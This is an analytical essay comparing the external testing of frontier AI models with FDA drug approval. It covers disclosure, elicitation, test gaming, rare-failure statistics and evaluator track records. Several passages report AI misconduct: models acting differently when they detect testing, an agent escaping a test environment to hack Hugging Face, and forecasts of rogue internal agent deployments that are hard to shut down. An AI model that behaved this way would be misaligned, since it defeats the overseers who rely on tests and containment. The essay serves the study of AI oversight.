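Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies also leave many important trials unreported. But the FDA knows that a trial is happening, while nobody has to tell CAISI about an AI test. Developers may be especially reluctant to disclose results that point to weak safeguards, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026).

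An outsider with enough access can learn a lot. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that a public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

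Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and companies would give it to a government evaluator too. In the confidence model, buyers are persuaded because they see the results for themselves, but readers of this assessment have to trust METR's judgment about evidence that, by its own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

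METR gave companies even more control in its first project of this kind, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A company could drop out without any announcement until it had approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left when the findings looked bad.

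### Results that depend on the tester

AI evaluations are harder to reproduce than blood tests. Two competent testers can get very different results from the same model, because the results depend on elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's abilities with better instructions, tools and repeated attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites 2024 work by METR in which elicitation affected performance on some tasks much more than the model version did. A new model could therefore look weaker than an old one only because its testers spent less time on elicitation.

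Too little testing makes a model look safer than it is, because testers who can't bring out a dangerous ability will report that the model lacks it. Yet evaluators often get very little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

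Many outside evaluators can only question a model and read its answers. They could learn more by testing a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests or by training the model further themselves, but a leak of either version could help criminals. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, with the deepest for models whose abilities have increased sharply.

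METR depends on the companies for access, as CAISI does, and this can also bias what it publishes. It takes no payment from them, but they give it free use of their models. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor especially relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though a customer choosing between two of them would probably want a comparison.

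Despite this dependence, METR (2026) publicly concluded in May 2026 that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey with too few people and poorly framed questions. Anthropic still gave METR the access it needed for the autumn assessment, but one company's tolerance is weak protection for an evaluator.

### Tests that developers can prepare for

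An AI developer can often run a published test before the government does and adjust the model until it passes. It can also train the model on similar questions. A pass may then show only that the model has learned to pass the test, a problem Kaur (2026) discusses in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A drug company can choose favourable patients and endpoints, but it can't train a drug to do well in a trial. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, according to *EvalDetectBench* (2026).

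Secret questions, like those in Scale's chemistry benchmark, make a test harder to prepare for, but outside scientists can't check whether they're any good. An evaluator could publish its old questions each time it wrote new ones, so others could at least judge its past work. That would be expensive, and some questions about weapons might never be safe to publish.

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

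Even a test that met all three conditions could provide little evidence about very rare events. Drug regulators know this problem well from drugs that damage the liver. FDA's *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), a guide for companies, calls such damage the most common single reason for withdrawing drugs on safety grounds over the previous fifty years. Most of the drugs withdrawn for this reason had caused death or the need for a transplant in no more than 1 in 10,000 patients. A company that had tested one of these drugs on 3,000 people would usually have seen no such cases.

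Statisticians can still estimate an upper limit on the risk. If each patient has a probability p of being injured, the chance of seeing no injuries among 3,000 patients is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1 in 1,000. After 3,000 patients without an injury, the FDA can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. A shortcut for estimating this limit, the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the number of patients.

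The FDA can go further because doctors know what comes before severe liver damage. Some patients have raised liver enzymes in their blood, a sign of injured cells, and raised bilirubin, a sign that the liver is failing to do its work. If nothing but the drug explains both signs, about one in ten such patients will die or need a transplant. Studies in Spain and Sweden confirmed this ratio. So if none of 3,000 patients has both signs, the rate of severe injury is probably no higher than 1 in 10,000.

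The FDA refused to approve dilevalol, a blood-pressure drug, because two of about 1,000 patients had these warning signs. Reviewers could recognize the danger from the signs without waiting for deaths in the trials.

The same arithmetic is much less reassuring for AI. If a model completes 3,000 test tasks without a dangerous failure, its true failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about a million failures. To bring the limit down to one in a billion, a tester would need three billion clean trials, all resembling real use. Computers can run far more trials than hospitals can, but a tester would learn little from a random sample of ordinary tasks about how the model would handle a determined attacker, who looks for the one request that works.

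Many of these failures would do no harm. A model might give a would-be poisoner useless advice, or somebody might catch the poisoner in time. But nobody knows what share would end in catastrophe, so AI evaluators have no equivalent of the liver specialists' one-in-ten figure. Testers may also not think to test for the failure that matters. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

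Kaur works out which claims a safety test can support. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% or 0.5% of a certain kind of prompt, and thinks the two rates equally likely. If the model answers 520 prompts without a harmful answer, the chance that the higher rate is the true one falls from 50% to about 7%. But if the two possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result lowers that chance only to about 44%. Existing tests can therefore provide useful evidence about common failures, but they are far too small to do so for rare ones.

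A better test can provide more evidence than a bigger one. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team of attackers would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team tries once and fails, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 50% to 10%. If a dangerous model failed on 1 in 1,000 ordinary prompts and a safe one on 1 in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence. But if the team could also break safe models 90% of the time, its failure would not help evaluators tell the two kinds apart. To learn these rates, evaluators would have to try their attacks on models whose dangers they already knew, and for catastrophic risks they have few such models, if any.

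### Disasters that don't happen

Experience in other countries showed Americans that the FDA had been right about thalidomide. The same happened on a smaller scale with dilevalol, when a study of patients in Portugal found fatal liver injuries. Comparison with other countries also embarrassed the agency during the drug lag.

An AI evaluator would often have no such comparison. If the United States kept a model off the market and another country released it, a criminal in that country could use it to attack American hospitals or to make a disease that spread to America. The disaster would prove the evaluator's warning correct, but Americans would be among the victims, so they would have less reason to feel that the evaluator had protected them.

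The comparison would still work for harms limited to the user. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, officials could compare countries that allowed the chatbot with countries that didn't. The comparison fails for the catastrophic risks that make people want an AI evaluator.

If the developer fixes the fault before release, or every government blocks the model, no disaster will happen to show that the evaluator's warning was right. People who never believed the warning could then call it a false alarm, and it would be hard to prove them wrong.

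A dangerous model could also be on sale for years without causing a disaster. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance of a disaster at 1% a year, while the developer puts it at 1 in 10,000. Someone who started out thinking each was equally likely to be right would still give the evaluator a 48% chance of being right after ten years without a disaster. By then the developer would have replaced the model many times. An evaluator could therefore have almost no record on catastrophes for decades, even if it did excellent work.

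### Hacking and other quick checks

Hacking ability is easier to judge. An evaluator that thinks a model can break into a certain kind of computer system can test it on a copy and may learn the answer the same day. Security engineers can then confirm that the weakness is real and check whether a repair works. The evaluator could build a record of correct findings this way before any real attack occurs.

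Some of the evaluators' judgments can also be checked against the incidents of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped from the closed environment of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). Two months earlier, METR had published its view that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents of February and March couldn't make such deployments very hard to shut down, but it expected this to change substantially within months.

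The escape makes METR's first claim look more credible, though an agent that breaks out during a test isn't quite what METR described. It is little evidence for or against the forecast that rogue agents would become harder to stop. Evaluators also can't calculate a failure rate from a few incidents, particularly when companies may be the only ones who know about others. But anyone can now compare what evaluators wrote about these models before the summer with what the agents did. Dated forecasts are useful because they allow this kind of check, and a government body could publish more of them.

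Evaluators are also getting better access. Companies had the right to approve METR's public report under some earlier arrangements, but not in its spring project. METR (2026) says the deeper access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that previous projects had needed. Chan and Huamani report that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, have both supported putting independent evaluators inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out ways to publish what such evaluators find, from a bare statement that a review took place to a detailed report. Companies could ask the evaluators to redact sensitive facts, but the evaluators would keep control of the report. A standard rating might also let readers compare companies, which METR avoided doing.

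The FDA didn't begin with good tests either. When Congress gave it the veto in 1938, the modern sequence of drug trials was decades away. Carpenter and Ezell note that the agency's standards developed alongside pharmacology and experimental methods, and that cancer researchers, especially at the National Cancer Institute, strongly influenced the agency's idea of testing drugs in phases. This history is a good reason not to demand a finished science of AI evaluation before creating an evaluator with real powers.

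But the FDA could block drugs while the science was still improving, so companies had to keep bringing it data. AI companies can stop cooperating with CAISI or METR whenever they like. The FDA's liver rule also came from decades of observing patients whom drugs had injured. AI evaluators can learn in the same way from hijacked agents and deleted databases, because these incidents are survivable and happen often enough to count. But they can't wait for several catastrophes to happen before learning the warning signs of another.
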